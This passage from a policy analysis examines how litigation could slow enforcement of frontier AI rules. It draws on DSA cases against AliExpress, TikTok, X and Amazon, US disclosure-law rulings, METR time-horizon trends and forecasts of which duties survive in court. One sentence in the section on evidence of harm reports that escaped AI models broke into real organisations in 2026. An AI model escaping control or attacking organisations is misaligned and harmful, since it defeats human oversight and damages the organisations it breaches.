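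The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) sets out a much longer list of promises, made by the Chinese-owned shopping site AliExpress. The company agreed to check sellers' identities more thoroughly, bring in outside specialists to look for fake listings that lead to counterfeit goods, and give researchers access to public data. An independent trustee reports to the Commission on its progress. Breaking a commitment counts as a breach of the DSA, so the Commission could fine AliExpress without first proving the original complaint.

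AliExpress's commitments did not cover everything, and on 20 July 2026 the European Commission fined it €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and was considering its options. The company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing the breach.

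TikTok's second set of commitments concerned its advertising archive. The case dates from February 2024, and the preliminary findings from May 2025 (European Interest, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising*). TikTok agreed to show each advertisement in full, including the web addresses it links to, and to update the archive faster (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). The deadlines range from two to 12 months, depending on the commitment (MediaPost), and the term is five years (MLex, *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal*, 2026).

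The Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on the transparency of its advertising repository on the same day it fined X €120 million, partly over X's repository (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025). A senior EU official said the aim was "not to impose fines at all costs but to see platforms comply" (Agence Europe, *European Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency of its advertising repository*).

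TikTok has sued over its DSA fee, Ofcom's information notices and two data protection fines, but it settled over the advertising archive, which suggests that companies decide issue by issue whether to litigate. Amazon fought the same archive duty for more than two years and lost in the General Court. The AI Act, like the DSA, lets the Commission accept binding commitments, so some of the Act's most important outcomes may be reached without a court judgment.

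### Few developers, with a lot to lose

Frontier AI laws cover far fewer companies than online safety laws, so a regulator can deal with much of the industry through a few settlements. The largest developers also earn too much in Europe and California to defy regulators as 4chan has. But they can afford to litigate for years, and one determined company can shape the case law, as xAI has begun to do in the United States.

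Some developers also had a say in the rules. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, drawing on comments from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals, including model providers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before any law required them to. A company with such a framework would find it hard to argue that writing one is unduly burdensome.

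Taking part in the drafting doesn't stop a company from suing, though. The industry group CCIA said that the final Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Even a company that signed the Code might object to how the Commission applies it.

### Facts and opinions in a safety framework

Frontier AI duties mostly concern tests and documents, whereas many of the child safety laws that American courts have blocked restrict what people can see or say online. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that courts have generally let governments regulate what software does, even when disagreeing about whether software is speech. But it advises lawmakers to assume that judges will strongly protect AI models under the First Amendment.

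A duty to publish a document is harder to separate from speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, argue in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that such laws remain viable but can no longer count on lenient review by the courts. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, tie the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

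xAI's challenge to California's training data law shows how uncertain the lenient *Zauderer* test has become. Judge Bernal was inclined to see the summaries the law requires as factual and uncontroversial, but he chose a stricter test because the Supreme Court has used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He then found it too early to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary, so xAI can still argue that it does.

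Scientific disagreement can also make a factual statement "controversial". Sokhansanj and Arnold compare a 2019 ruling that upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones with later rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller. Experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic risks from AI. A law that made developers warn customers that their models might cause a catastrophe would therefore be at serious risk of being blocked in court.

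SB 53 is easier to defend because each developer writes its own framework and reaches its own conclusions. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California could require platforms to disclose their existing moderation policies, and a safety framework is a similar kind of document. But California defines "catastrophic risk" and makes developers explain how they handle it, which is a little like making X report on hate speech in categories the state had chosen. SB 53 is also less closely connected to a sale than the training data law is, because a customer comparing two chatbots may want to know what data they were trained on, while a biological attack would mostly harm people other than the customer.

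If courts apply strict scrutiny to frameworks, lawmakers will have few alternatives. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that First Amendment doctrine has already pushed lawmakers away from prohibitions and towards disclosure. That argument mainly concerns online content, and a ban on selling an unsafe model might survive a challenge that would defeat a ban on false posts. But Congress and the states have shown much less interest in such bans than in disclosure requirements.

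### Who may fill in the AI Act?

European scholars have focused on who makes the rules. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Martin Ebers argued that the Court of Justice would treat the Code of Practice as "part of EU law" once the Commission approved it through an implementing act, because companies would follow it in practice. The third draft required outside experts to assess the riskiest models before release, a requirement he said was not in the Act. An implementing act cannot add to the law it implements, so in his view approving the draft would have exceeded the Commission's powers.

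This objection is more than theoretical, because the Commission lost the fee cases to Meta and TikTok after putting general rules in the wrong kind of legal act. The objection would matter most if the Commission fined a company only for departing from the Code. The Commission can avoid much of the risk by basing each decision on the Act and using the Code only as evidence of good practice. In *The GPAI Code of Practice*, Gil Gasiola (2025) was more optimistic about the Code's final version, calling it "delayed, yet full of promise".

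Under the *Meroni* doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment, EU lawmakers may not delegate wide political choices that a court can't check against objective criteria. In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo argues that both the DSA and the AI Act delegate such choices by letting companies decide, under the Commission's supervision, how to protect values such as public health and society as a whole.

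The argument seems stronger against the DSA, which requires platforms to assess risks to things like civic debate. The Code's safety chapter focuses on more specific dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a judge would have more to measure a company's decision against. But those details come from the Code, so Ebers's objection that Parliament should have written them applies here too. The EU courts would probably try to interpret the duties narrowly before striking them down, especially since the General Court has upheld the DSA's heavier duties against Amazon's other objections.

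### Deference and missing disasters

Courts often defer to public bodies on technical and security questions. The General Court asked only whether the DSA's threshold was "manifestly inappropriate", and the appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude. An AI regulator can expect some similar deference if it has done the technical work. But the European AI Office has a small evaluation unit and may sometimes know much less about a model than its developer.

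Thin evidence of harm could also make AI rules harder to defend in court. No AI model is known to have enabled a biological attack that killed large numbers of people, whereas child safety regulators can point to injuries that have already happened. The evidence is better for cyberattacks, because the escaped models of 2026 broke into real organisations. EU judges also accept precautionary rules, and they were not persuaded by Amazon's argument that its checks had worked well so far. In the United States, a state that defends a disclosure law as useful to customers may not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, though it would need more evidence to justify keeping a model off the market.

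### A hundredfold in two years

AI models change faster than social networks do, so a court delay matters more for AI rules. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months.

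If the length of tasks that the newest models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times during a 24-month lawsuit. The newest models at the end of the case could then complete tasks about a hundred times as long as the newest models could at the start (2^6.7 ≈ 100). Even an eight-month dispute, about as long as the one over Ofcom's notices, would cover a nearly fivefold increase.

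The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A change of 10% either way would put the two-year increase between about 67-fold and 170-fold. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them.

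Being able to complete tasks a hundred times as long does not make a model a hundred times as capable, let alone as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

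Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and progress is slower on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

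Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time-horizon estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also thinks the gap is growing. But courts would struggle to keep up even with much slower progress, because a time horizon that doubled only every seven months would still grow about elevenfold during a two-year case.

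Suppose the Commission orders Calder Systems to add a safeguard to a model called C1 in January 2027, and a judge, unusually, suspends the order. The court upholds the order in January 2029, but if Calder has released a new model every four months, C1 is by then six generations old. Few customers still use it, and Calder may already have withdrawn it.

The judgment could still be useful. Its interpretation of the AI Act would apply to Calder's newer models, so the next dispute might be shorter. C1 also has the same abilities as before, and if Calder had let people download it, copies could remain in use for years.

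Delay weakens rules much less when they apply to a developer across successive models. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year, and to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A company that lost a two-year lawsuit over that duty would still have to publish its current framework. An order about a particular model could have a similar effect if it also covered successors with the same dangerous ability. TikTok similarly promised not to replace its rewards programme with another that had the same effect.

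### Six duties, six forecasts

The percentages below are judgments, not frequencies calculated from the cases. They estimate the chance that the substance of a duty will still be in force after courts decide the first serious challenges to it. Confidence means how well the older cases support the forecast.

| Duty or power | Chance of surviving | Likely enforcement speed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
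| Designation as a systemic-risk model (EU) | 90% | Duties apply at once; a judgment takes 2 to 3 years | High |
| Confidential answers to a regulator | 95% in the EU, 75% in the US | Weeks, or 8 to 36 months if the company sues | High in the EU, medium in the US |
| Public safety frameworks (California and New York) | 65% | Immediate, unless a judge blocks the law | Low |
| Incident reports | 85% | Days or weeks; years if the company disputes the duty | Medium |
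| Orders to restrict a model | 80% for the power, 55% for a contested order | Days in an emergency, otherwise 1 to 5 years | Low |
| Fines (EU) | 95% for the power, 60% for a large fine in full | 2 to 3 years to secure payment, 5 or more to become final | Medium |

Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat all failed to overturn their designations. Their losses are a less certain guide to what will happen when the Commission designates AI models individually. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that new training methods and more efficient computing were already undermining the main test, so individual decisions may become more common. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes systemic risk as a flexible but uncertain legal category. That flexibility helps the Commission cover new models, but it also gives developers more to dispute than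 Amazon had, because Amazon's designation rested on a user count.

The Ofcom, X Corp and Meta rulings all suggest that confidential disclosure duties will survive court challenges, and OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the AI Office's questions without going to court. The American figure is lower because the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement for confidential reports on risks to children. A duty that survives can still achieve little because, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes, more documentation from a process the provider controls is not necessarily independent verification.

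**Public frameworks.** *X Corp. v. Bonta* and the ruling on children's risk reports count against the survival of duties to publish frameworks, while the refusal to block California's training data law counts in their favour. The Ninth Circuit's decision in xAI's appeal could raise or lower the estimate considerably. New York's law has somewhat better prospects because the Second Circuit has been more receptive to disclosure requirements. Courts also seem more likely to strike down part of these duties than all of them, keeping descriptions of tests and procedures but removing predictions about catastrophe. That would count as survival only if the remaining framework still told the public how the developer manages its most serious risks.

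No court has ruled on a duty to report a serious AI incident. The closest evidence comes from regulators' demands for information, which have mostly survived court challenges, and from Italy's fine on OpenAI. That fine was partly for an unreported data breach, but it was overturned because the wrong authority had imposed it. Companies are more likely to dispute whether an incident was serious or a report was late than to challenge the duty as compelled speech, and those disputes could last as long as X Corp's three-year dispute in Australia.

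Even a prompt report may not lead to action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the AI Act leaves intervention against general-purpose models to the Commission's discretion. It also notes that EU citizens have no private right of action under the Act, so an injured person could not use the Act to sue the developer if the Commission did nothing.

The cases give mixed evidence on how quickly an order to restrict a model would take effect. Anthropic withdrew two models soon after the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Brazil forced X to comply within weeks by blocking it. However, the Irish order against TikTok's data transfers had not taken effect more than 57 months after the inquiry began. The Commission could face similar delays, because a developer could challenge each step the Commission must take before restricting a model. A judge would also be more willing to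 suspend an order that threatened most of a company's European income than one requiring a report.

**Fines.** The Commission took 24 months to fine X and 28 to fine AliExpress. If it opened an AI Act investigation in January 2027 and worked at the same pace, it would impose a fine between January and May 2029 and receive the money or a guarantee about three months later. Amazon's case in Luxembourg shows that a regulator can prove a breach and still lose the whole fine, which is why the estimate for a particular fine is so much lower than the estimate for the power to fine. California would take longer to secure any money because its attorney general must first win in court.
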